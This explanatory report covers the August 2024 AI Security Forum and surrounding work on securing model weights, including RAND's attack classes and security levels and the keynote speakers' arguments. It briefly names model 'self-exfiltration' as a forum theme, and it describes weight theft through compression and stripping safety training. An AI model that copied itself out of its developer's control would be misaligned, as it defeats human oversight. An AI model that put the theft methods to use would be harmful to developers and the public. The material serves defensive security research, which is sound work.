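# The AI Security Forum in Las Vegas, August 2024

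## The forum of 8 August 2024: organisers, programme and surviving record

The AI Security Forum '24 was a one-day meeting in Las Vegas on Thursday 8 August 2024 about the security of advanced AI systems, especially how to prevent their theft. Its organisers planned for about 180 researchers, engineers and policy people, at a venue eight minutes' drive from the main site of the hacker conference DEF CON 32. People had to apply to attend. The event page (AI Security Forum, 2024) asked for applications before 20 July and said that early applicants had a better chance of an invitation because space was limited.

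A thief would most want an AI company's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that hold what it can do. A large model has billions of them. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, data and skilled work, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, out of the company's sight, and can also retrain it. Retraining can remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, because that habit is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the forum's organisers, gave an example in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk he published shortly before the event. He said his research group had spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released with its weights, and a thief could do the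 same to a far stronger model.

DEF CON is the largest annual gathering of "ethical" hackers, who look for security flaws so they can be fixed. Goldman (2024), in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*, put its attendance at 30,000 and listed generative AI among the main topics that year. Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, and the US defence research agency DARPA held the semifinal of a contest for AI systems that find and patch software flaws, so many of the people the forum's organisers wanted were already going to be in Las Vegas.

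### Origins and organisers

The forum grew out of a smaller meeting. On 10 August 2023, just before DEF CON 31, Wim van der Schoot ran a half-day event, the Existential InfoSec (information security) Forum, or X-InfoSec Forum. He had support from the grantmaker EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The event was not affiliated with DEF CON but took place a short walk from its main venue.

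According to the AI Security Forum's *X-InfoSec Forum '23* (2023) page, the event was meant to strengthen the community of security specialists working to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Much of this concerned careers. The organisers offered job leads, mentors and feedback from practitioners, and they wanted software engineers who might move into the field within two years as well as people already in it. The afternoon was to start with ninety minutes of keynotes, followed after a break by ninety minutes of workshops on subjects such as defence against nation-states and AI models' hacking abilities. The organisers named only one speaker in advance, Jason Clinton, who runs security at the AI company Anthropic. In his February 2024 talk, Ladish recalled "about 100 people" at DEF CON, most likely referring to this event.

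Four people organised the 2024 forum: Ladish, Charlie Rogers-Smith, Jacob Lagerros and Caleb Parikh. Two bodies ran it together. One was Palisade Research, a nonprofit under Ladish's direction that studies what AI systems could do in the wrong hands and builds demonstrations of dangerous abilities for policymakers. The other was the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where Parikh handled urgent queries about the event. They presented it as a continuation of the 2023 meeting, but it had changed. The word "existential" was gone from the name, and six hours had become fourteen, dinner and the late evening included. Careers no longer figured among the core themes, which were now:

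- the security of AI companies' intellectual property
- evaluations of what AI models can do in hacking, and policy for those abilities
- attacks on AI systems
- "self-exfiltration", meaning a model that copies itself out of its developer's control
- threat models, that is, accounts of who might attack and how.

The organisers gave their reasons for holding the event in *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24, a 1-day pre-DEFCON event* (Rogers-Smith, 2024), posted on 12 July on the EA Forum, effective altruism's online discussion board. They saw a significant chance of "transformative AI" within ten years and thought that securing such systems lay "on the critical path to preventing a global catastrophe", but were unsure whether anyone would manage it in time. They hoped a day together would give people in the field a shared picture of the state of AI and its security, draw talent towards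 the worst gaps, and start some collaborations.

In his talk, Ladish gave the longer argument behind that short notice. He said the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property of the F-35 fighter alone, but China obtained many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors and working inwards from there. He said frontier AI companies have equally complex supply chains and software. His informed guess was that most of them could not fully withstand even well-resourced criminals, let alone a leading intelligence service.

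Ladish did not think that competition would close the gap. Companies have good commercial reasons to guard their weights, but he argued that those reasons justify much less protection than it would take to stop a top state attacker. Reaching that level might take five years of research, a figure he took from work at RAND, the US policy research organisation. He loosely guessed that it might also take a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid for this alone would fall behind rivals that did not, so he wanted some form of partnership with government. Governments employ the best attackers, and their spies can test a defence in ways that would be illegal for a hired tester, such as planting an employee. He thought the best defenders mostly work at technology companies.

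The budget figure is uncertain, but any cost large enough to slow a company down creates the same problem. It is less clear how a one-day meeting could help. It could introduce engineers to one another and to officials, but it could not change what a company gains or loses by spending on security. Ladish was optimistic for other reasons. He said that security, unlike the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, called for no new fundamental science, and that the field was growing quickly. In 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, had been Anthropic's whole security team. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people.

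The guest list fits the idea of a partnership. Rogers-Smith wrote that the organisers were inviting a group similar to the one that came in 2023, and gave its rough make-up:

- 30–40% from AI labs and research organisations, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind
- 20–25% from universities
- 15–20% from government agencies and think tanks, such as RAND and the US cybersecurity agency CISA
- about 15% from other technology companies, such as Microsoft and Intel
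- 10–15% independent researchers, consultants, nonprofits and funders.

If the planned mix had held across 180 places, 54 to 72 people would have come from AI labs and research organisations, and 27 to 36 from government and think tanks. The closest thing to an attendance record is on the page for a later forum in Washington, where the AI Security Forum (2025) lists Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, RAND and the US Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce among the organisations whose leaders had attended its meetings around DEF CON and in Paris. The list does not show which organisations were represented at which meeting.

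### The announced programme

The organisers announced six keynote speakers for five talks, with Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav sharing one.

| Announced title | Speaker | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab security progress and challenges | Jason Clinton | Chief information security officer, Anthropic |
| Evaluating cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models | Mikel Rodriguez | Head of AI red teaming, Google DeepMind |
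| Securing model weights report: Gaps and work to be done | Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav | Director of the Meselson Center, RAND; chief executive, Pattern Labs |
| Forecasting AGI developments and security implications | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Managing partner of the investment firm Situational Awareness |
| Hardware security challenges for compute governance | Tim Fist | Senior technology fellow, Institute for Progress |

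A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points before an enemy does. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development through the specialised chips it runs on. Nevo and Lahav spoke about a report on protecting model weights that they had written with colleagues for RAND. Ladish had praised the report in his own talk as a roadmap for the field.

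Four of the five titles concern protecting AI or the hardware it runs on, while Rodriguez's concerns AI as a possible attacker. The two subjects are related because the better a model is at breaking into computers, the more harm a thief could do with it.

The AI Security Forum's *Workshops* page lists three afternoon sessions. David Haber of Lakera, an AI security company, was listed for "Advancing AI Security with the World's Largest AI Red Team", and Yarin Gal of the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) for "Questions & Directions in Frontier Model Security". The third was a workshop by Nevo and Lahav in which participants would help rank the gaps and opportunities in the field. Together with their keynote, this looks like a plan to present the open problems in the morning and have participants rank them in the afternoon.

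The AI Security Forum's *Draft Schedule* (2024) lists registration at 10:00, opening remarks at 10:30, and two half-hour keynote blocks starting at 10:45 and 11:30. Four one-hour workshop sessions were to follow lunch, the first starting at 13:00 and the last at 17:30, with half-hour breaks between them. The organisers also expected a lot of time for one-to-one conversations alongside the workshops. Closing remarks were to end at 19:00, with dinner afterwards.

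On those timings, the five keynotes shared one hour, an average of twelve minutes each, while the workshops had four hours. Most of the day was therefore for discussion and small-group work rather than talks by well-known speakers. The public list of three workshops is probably incomplete, because three is too few for an afternoon that could have run several at once.

### What survives of the day

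All of this describes what was planned. On 7 August, the day before the forum, the organisers added a warning to the top of the draft schedule that the current agenda was in Swapcard, an event app, and differed from the draft. The differences are not public. On the event page, the organisers had promised more speakers "shortly", but the AI Security Forum's *Speaker Bios* page lists only the same six. These six are therefore known only to have been announced, and one of them could have dropped out or changed subject.

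The organisers planned to record selected sessions and make them public, though speakers could opt out, according to the AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024), last edited on 3 August. Some other sessions would follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear as long as they do not reveal who said it or who was there. The organisers expected no journalists, and the whole event was off the record for public reporting, so reporters could not quote attendees. Goldman's article for *Fortune* is consistent with that policy. She quotes Clinton on AI and software flaws and mentions that he spoke at DEF CON, but does not mention the forum.

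No recording, transcript or attendee's account of the 2024 talks has come to light. Speakers' opt-outs may explain part of this. The AI Security Forum's *Vegas Forum Schedule* (2025), the organisers' working schedule for the next Las Vegas forum in August 2025, includes each speaker's privacy wishes. In it, Clinton's talk is marked as not to be recorded or shared, and as under the Chatham House Rule. A security chief describing his own company's defences has obvious reasons for such restrictions. The schedule lists none for Nevo's keynote or Lahav's conversation with Parikh. If Nevo and Lahav felt the same way in 2024, their joint talk stayed off the internet for some other reason, perhaps a shortage of time or cameras.

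Material that looks like a record of the forum comes from other events. Parikh's *Towards Extreme AI Security @ Vision Weekend US 2024* is a talk on the same subject, recorded at a Foresight Institute event. The forum also has a newsletter, but none of the four issues in Reletter's *AI Security Forum Substack* listing has a title that suggests a report on the meeting. The 2023 event is just as poorly documented. Under *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum* (2023), the notice for that event, a reader asked how it had gone and whether it had produced any research questions, but the page shows no answer.

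FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, is easily mistaken for an organiser of the August 2024 forum because it publishes talks from a meeting called the AI Security Forum. Those talks are from Paris in February 2025, a meeting that the AI Security Forum (2025) describes as co-run by FAR.AI and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Nothing connects FAR.AI with the Las Vegas meeting six months earlier. FAR.AI's *Past Events* page lists nothing between a workshop in Vienna in July 2024 and one in California that October, and its *2024 Year in Review* (2024) covers both workshops but not the forum. According to the AI Security Forum (2025), when the series returned to Las Vegas in August 2025, with about 200 places, the Fund's partner was ERA, which runs a research fellowship, and FAR.AI was again absent.

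The people involved are easier to trace than the content of their talks. Clinton, Nevo, Lahav, Lagerros and van der Schoot were all on the 2025 programme in Las Vegas, and the AI Security Forum's *About* page lists them among its advisers. Van der Schoot, who started the series, had by then joined Anthropic as a security engineer. The best evidence of what the speakers said in August 2024 is what they had already published. The fullest of these publications is the RAND report that Nevo and Lahav were due to discuss.

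## How model weights can be stolen, and RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* to give AI companies and governments a common language for discussing theft. Companies had begun to publish policies that promised stronger security for more capable models, but the policies did not yet contain concrete security plans, so outsiders could hardly judge the promises. The report, which RAND (2024) had published by June, two months before the forum, covers who might try to steal a model's weights, how they might do it, and what it would take to stop each kind of thief.

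The RAND report draws on published sources and interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were information security specialists in government, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. Jason Clinton and Wim van der Schoot are among those thanked in the report for their insights.

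### Routes and attackers

The team listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if several experts said such evidence existed but was not public, or if most of the experts who commented agreed that it was new but likely. Only five of the 38 are specific to AI, including distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The rest, such as software flaws, stolen passwords, tampered equipment, break-ins and bribery, also threaten banks and weapons laboratories. One weak spot is often enough for an attacker to steal the weights. A company that locks down its main servers can still lose them through a forgotten copy on a less protected machine.

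The authors sort attackers by what a single operation can draw on. They label the five classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity".

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
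| OC4 | Leading state hackers, standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, in OC3 even though they don't have a ten-person team or a million dollars, because a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as one against a crime syndicate. The budgets also understate what states can do. A state that already has a stock of secret software flaws, and people who know how to exploit them, spends little extra on another operation. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

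The experts then estimated how likely one operation of each class would be to carry out each vector, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). The authors showed them the tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Four of the results:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
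| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels (reading secrets from physical traces, such as a machine's emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

By these estimates, even an amateur has about a 50% chance of fooling an employee, while planting a spy among the job candidates is a method for states. But the estimates are for an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a well-defended AI company has an 80% chance of losing its model.

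RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" and generally asks for no defence against that route at that level, yet the score covers chances of success of up to 20%. Ten independent attempts at 20% each would succeed at least once 89% of the time. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds, but the cut-off doesn't account for this.

By the published scores, nine attack vectors are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states. "Securing AI Model Weights" gives the number as eight in one chapter and "about a dozen" in the summary. The mismatch matters little if readers treat the scores as rough, as the report describes them.

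### The five levels

Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3. The levels are cumulative and include about 167 recommended measures in total, depending on how one counts. SL1 has 26, SL2, SL3 and SL4 each add about 40, and SL5 adds 17.

SL1 consists of basic precautions, such as multifactor login, regular software updates and a log of who opened what. RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers. For SL2, a company applies the industry's best practice everywhere. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them whenever they move, and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

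At SL3, defenders must assume that an attacker has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. They cut the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who remain use the model through a software interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside red team gets the code and designs, and its tests include acting as a rogue insider. The company also needs two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

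From SL4 upwards, defenders no longer rely on software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use by shielding them inside the processor. The company vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and maintains four independent layers of security. These measures reduce productivity and convenience much more than those of SL3.

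SL5 requires a completely isolated network for all weights except those in production use. Everyone who enters is supervised, and protection has to match the US government's requirements for its most closely held secrets. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security. Staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in the service. RAND words its definitions more cautiously as the levels rise. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

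In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 "currently not possible". Some of the equipment it required did not yet exist, including a device that would hold a model's weights and answer queries without releasing them. They wrote that the critical measures might take significant time, "e.g., five years". Ladish used the same figure in his talk, but in the report it is an example rather than a forecast.

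They also thought that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) explained why in more detail. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign power plants a backdoor for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Companies would also need governments for the testing that Ladish had said only governments could do, and for anti-tampering technology that governments have been reluctant to share. Screening employees thoroughly might require changes to employment law. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposed that the government own them. He called for the ability to move to SL5 quickly if models became important enough, not for adopting it everywhere at once.

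For the near term, Nevo and colleagues had picked out eight urgent measures in 2024. Frontier companies had not fully adopted them, and the authors thought most were achievable within about a year by a company that made them a priority:

- a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights
- all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems
- fewer people with authorised access
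- interfaces that make it hard to copy the weights out
- a programme against insider threats
- several layers of defence
- outside red teams that realistically imitate the likely attackers
- confidential computing, the hardest of the eight.

Most of these belong to SL3. The immediate aim was to stop criminals and insiders. Defences against top-priority state operations were to be developed in parallel.

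### Why limits on outgoing data matter

The size of model weights helps the defender. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy takes about 185 days.

The slower connection gives the defenders more time to notice the theft, though it does not make theft impossible. If they have a 1% chance of catching the thief each day, a theft that takes 185 days has about a 16% chance of finishing undetected, compared with about 99% for one that takes a single night.

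This calculation leaves out compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, because they can accept a slow and expensive repair afterwards. That would cut the 185 days to between two and twelve, and the thief's chance of finishing undetected would be about 90% or better. The experiments used models with far fewer than a trillion parameters, though the results suggest that larger ones compress more easily. The calculation also leaves out physical theft. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and network limits don't affect it, which is why RAND's SL5 also has rules to stop authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

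A cap on the total amount of outgoing data is harder to get around than a limit on its speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The example model would still take up 20 gigabytes after hundredfold compression. But the cap has to cover every way out of the building and still let legitimate users get their answers.

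RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting output. Some thought limits were extremely useful and would hardly trouble legitimate users, while others thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Much depends on who the users are. At six bytes a word, 1 megabit per second carries about 1.8 billion words a day. That is ample for a research laboratory, but only 18 words per person for a service with 100 million daily users. Text compresses much better than weights do, so caps could be tighter. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes letting the strongest model give only very short answers to a weaker one, which would then write the full reply for the user.

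### Evidence, costs and scope

RAND acknowledges that its framework rests on expert judgement. The scores are a rough average of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The experts largely agreed about everyday hacking and about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about states, the attackers that most worried the forum's organisers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so a compromise between them gives a benchmark that neither group believes in.

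*Securing AI Model Weights* gives several reasons why its estimates may be too low. Most state attacks never become public, and capable states probably have methods that outside experts have not thought of. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign thief, but a company would have a much harder time if its own government were willing to break in. Testing a finished system against attackers of the right class would provide better evidence than more interviews, but only governments could run such a test for OC4 and OC5. The report describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

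The RAND report lists measures for each level but does not estimate what each level would cost. According to the report, cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and the experts differed widely over the cost and value of the more disruptive SL4 and SL5 measures.

The framework also covers only closed weights. According to the report, guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has released them to the public. The report takes no position on whether to release weights, except that the decision should depend on the risks. It also excludes source code, training data, sabotage, and misuse through a company's normal service. One reason for starting with weights was that they are the more tractable problem. At RAND's *Safeguarding Large Language Models and Why This Matters* (2024), a panel in Washington three weeks before the forum, Nevo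 said that weights are usually easier to secure than the code base, so a thief who has reached the weights has probably reached the code as well, according to AFCEA's *AI Experts Urge Security, Model Protection and Global Cooperation*.

### Later work on the framework

RAND made minor revisions to the report in June 2024, adding acknowledgements, correcting formatting and making one addition to the appendix on attack vectors. The larger changes came in separate publications two years later.

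*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which Nevo co-authored, addresses one of the gaps in scope. Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. The paper identifies 44 attack vectors for them and proposes a parallel scale of five security levels. A cap on outgoing data helps protect weights because the files are large, but it does little for insights, since a thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The main defence proposed is compartmentalisation, which means that few people ever know the whole of an important idea. At the upper levels this could bring restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, which would be hard on researchers who are used to talking freely.

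Others have begun to turn the levels into a standard, which the 2024 report was not. The programme of a workshop on data centre security at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a "RAND SL3 Standard". *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is a public draft of a standard for SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They thank Clinton and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, among other contributors.

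The draft starts with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adopts a physical limit on outgoing data. Weights would stay within a single facility, and any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement.

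*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. But RAND has become more optimistic about protecting them in data centres that run trained models and do not train new ones. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), developers could build such facilities to SL5 today with proven technology. Data would pass through devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction. Such a centre would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND proposes detailed design and a prototype as the next steps.

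## What the other keynote speakers were arguing in 2024

RAND matched defences to attackers but did not forecast when the strongest attackers would target AI companies. Of the announced speakers, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most alarming forecast. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

### How soon security has to withstand states

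Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, on 4 June 2024. He expected AGI as early as 2027, mostly because he expected recent progress to continue. He estimated that OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years, and he saw no reason for the next jump to be smaller. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), he explained what this meant for security.

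Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4 would do China little good. He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself, because China could run thousands of copies, catch up within months, and force the United States into a race in which neither side had time for safety. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. Like RAND, he thought protection against states would take years to build, so if AGI was three or four years away, the work had to start at once.

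He thought protecting research secrets was even more urgent, because the labs were already working out the methods that would produce AGI. By his estimate, better methods made computing about three times as effective each year. Over three or four years, that compounds to roughly 30 to 100 times, near the top of his range of 10 to 100 for what the secrets might be worth. He guessed that US export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so a leak of one year's methods could cancel out the controls' effect.

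The thefts Aschenbrenner described were simple. According to US prosecutors, a Google engineer pasted AI code into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner wrote that the man was caught only because he then made other mistakes, such as promptly starting a company in China. Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

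He proposed a remedy in two stages. Labs could start by copying secretive trading firms, which protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Perhaps a few dozen people at each lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, and a lab could vet and monitor that many. Later, labs would need measures that only government could provide, including isolated data centres guarded like military bases, security clearances, and prison for people who leaked.

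He knew this would slow research down, but argued that US labs working at 90% speed and keeping their results would be better off than labs working at full speed and losing everything. He did not show that the slowdown would be only 10%, and a country that lost its secrets would still have its chips, its engineers and their future ideas. He also cited a precedent from 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite unpublished. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, had nothing to check their result against, and chose heavy water for their reactor instead. This is a good example of secrecy working, although the secret was so valuable only because the German physicists had made a mistake.

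Six days before the forum, Kannegieter (2024) disputed the forecast in *AI Timelines and National Security*. He argued that current models matched patterns and could not reason, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Kannegieter feared that leaders who believed in a decisive race ending in 2027 could justify almost anything, from nationalising labs to shutting out foreign researchers. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

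Most of this doesn't undermine the security argument. If protection against states takes five years to develop and AGI arrives in 2034, the work can wait until 2029 but is still necessary. A later arrival mainly weakens the case for emergency powers.

A more serious objection is that Aschenbrenner's plan would weaken oversight. Kannegieter wrote that if the labs had secret breakthroughs that answered his doubts, they should publish them for others to test. The plan would prevent that, so outsiders would have to take a lab's word about how capable its models were and how well it controlled them. An employee who warned the public about an unsafe model could also face prison, and Aschenbrenner proposed no exception for that case. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay from July 2024, goes further and argues that describing AI as a contest between nations makes that dangerous contest more likely.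 This is plausible, but it isn't a reason for a lab to leave its weights unprotected from criminals.

As of December 2026, the AGI forecast has a year left, and Kannegieter's evidence has held up much worse than Aschenbrenner's trend. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot reason about anything new. AI also does much of the work of building AI. *Securing the AI-Powered Future* (Clinton, 2025) reports that Claude was writing 80 to 90% of Anthropic's code by 2025. Aschenbrenner expected AI to go further and automate all of AI research.

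The period covered by his forecast of a leak ended in June 2026, but the public cannot tell whether it came true. Successful spies do not announce their thefts, and a Chinese lab that starts using an American method may have invented it independently.

### What the companies could and could not stop

Jeffrey Ladish reached a similar conclusion without relying on a prediction of when AGI would arrive. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, posted on 19 July 2024, he guessed that most labs were between RAND's SL2 and SL3 but needed SL5 to defend against their likely attackers. He expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies, though the models of the time were too weak for this to be a catastrophe.

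Ladish based his argument partly on the cost of hacking. Ordinary computers had become much safer since 2000, so attackers had to find flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Such a flaw can cost millions of dollars to find, and each use risks exposing it. He concluded that the best state hackers can get into almost any target but have to choose which ones are worth the expense, and that a leading AI lab would be.

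Private hackers can do a lot of damage too. Lapsus$, a group that Ladish half-jokingly called teenagers, broke into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 by deceiving people, and stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees. Ladish also had evidence for RAND's point that most state attacks never become public. Most of the targets in leaked documents from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had never appeared in public reports of hacking. This evidence cannot show how many hidden attacks hit AI companies.

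He also thought a stolen model would be more dangerous than the same model in its developer's hands. The labs' plans for handling powerful AI depend on caution, such as using a model for safety research before giving it wider tasks. Anyone willing to steal a model to catch up is unlikely to follow those plans.

Ladish's proposed partnership with government could go as far as partial nationalisation. He favoured some centralisation because every extra company gives attackers another chance, and some companies will always have weaker security than others. But a single project would put everything valuable in one place, and Ladish noted that the NSA and the FBI had been hacked. He worried about a government with sole control of such a powerful technology and had no detailed plan for preventing abuse.

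The most disputable claim is that the burden of tighter security makes voluntary action hopeless. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage accepts that a company which tightens security alone will fall behind, but argues that companies could reduce the burden by funding research and development together. Joint funding helps with equipment every lab needs, such as the special security chips that Ladish wanted for data centres, but it helps less with the daily inconvenience of giving fewer people access.

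Later assessments mostly support Ladish's view. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* found no sign that the leading companies could stop state-level theft by 2027, and noted that their safety policies explicitly allow them to abandon costly plans. A speaker in *Security*, a later talk that FAR.AI published, said the field was not on track to have even the option of SL5.

Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first chief information security officer in April 2023, after more than ten years at Google. He had most recently led security there for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*. In late 2023 he told a reporter that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file", which contained the model's weights, as VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* records. He said the company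 cared less about its intellectual property than about keeping a powerful technology away from criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

Anthropic had described its defences in *Frontier Model Security* in July 2023, three months after he arrived. The main one is two-party control. Nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs access must give a colleague a reason and gets it for a limited time. This makes it much harder for a thief to succeed by bribing one person or stealing one password. It does not stop two people working together, or an intruder who has taken over the system that grants approvals. Anthropic also adopted two existing standards for secure software, partly so that anyone could trace a model back to the company that made it. It was still putting all these measures in place at the time, and said more capable models would need more.

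At a workshop in San Francisco in May 2024, summarised in Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), the Anthropic engineer Keri Warr proposed a speed limit on outgoing data as well. Warr argued that a small part of a model is useless to a thief, and that the limit would not hinder researchers.

These measures are suited to defending against criminals and insiders. Clinton did not claim in his interview, nor did Anthropic in its post, that the company could keep out a determined state. VentureBeat also quoted Sella Nevo, who said the industry was not on track to protect weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years.

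Supporters of open models doubted that the effort was worthwhile. William Falcon of Lightning AI said it was too late, because people everywhere already knew how to train models. Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said that security usually comes from openness and that relying on obscurity is bad practice. Patry's principle is sound for software, where more readers find more bugs, but weights are more like the key to a lock than its design, and a company can publish the design while keeping the key. Falcon's point depends on how far ahead the best closed models are. Clinton agreed that the open models of 2023 were not the ones he worried about.

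Clinton's most testable prediction was that attackers would find software flaws far more easily, so companies would go from monthly patches to daily ones within "a year, maybe two". His timing was somewhat early, but evidence from 2026 supports the direction he predicted.

### Testing AI models as hackers

Mikel Rodriguez's subject was whether AI would make attackers stronger. In 2024 most researchers tested this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Others asked models multiple-choice questions about hacking, measured how much models helped human users, or tested them on a cyber range, a simulated network with several machines.

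Rodriguez's team at Google DeepMind thought these tests were of limited use to defenders, because a hospital cannot learn what to fix from a high score on one puzzle. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring the cost of attacks instead. Difficult attacks have been rare partly because they take months of expert work, and AI could make the expensive steps cheap. The team wanted to track the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks, much as economists track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year.

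They built it in four stages:

- They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, together with records of past breaches, and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware.
- They divided each attack into steps, from scouting the target to stealing the data, and used breach records and expert estimates to find the steps that cost attackers most.
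- They took 50 challenges that test those steps from the private collection of Pattern Labs, Dan Lahav's company. The challenges were unpublished, so a model could not have seen the answers in training.
- They ran a model on them, with the aim of estimating how much it would cut an attacker's costs.

The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often got the syntax of a command wrong, or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

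The results by skill were more surprising. The last column below gives the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages and add up to 11 of 50, assuming that each challenge belongs to one group.
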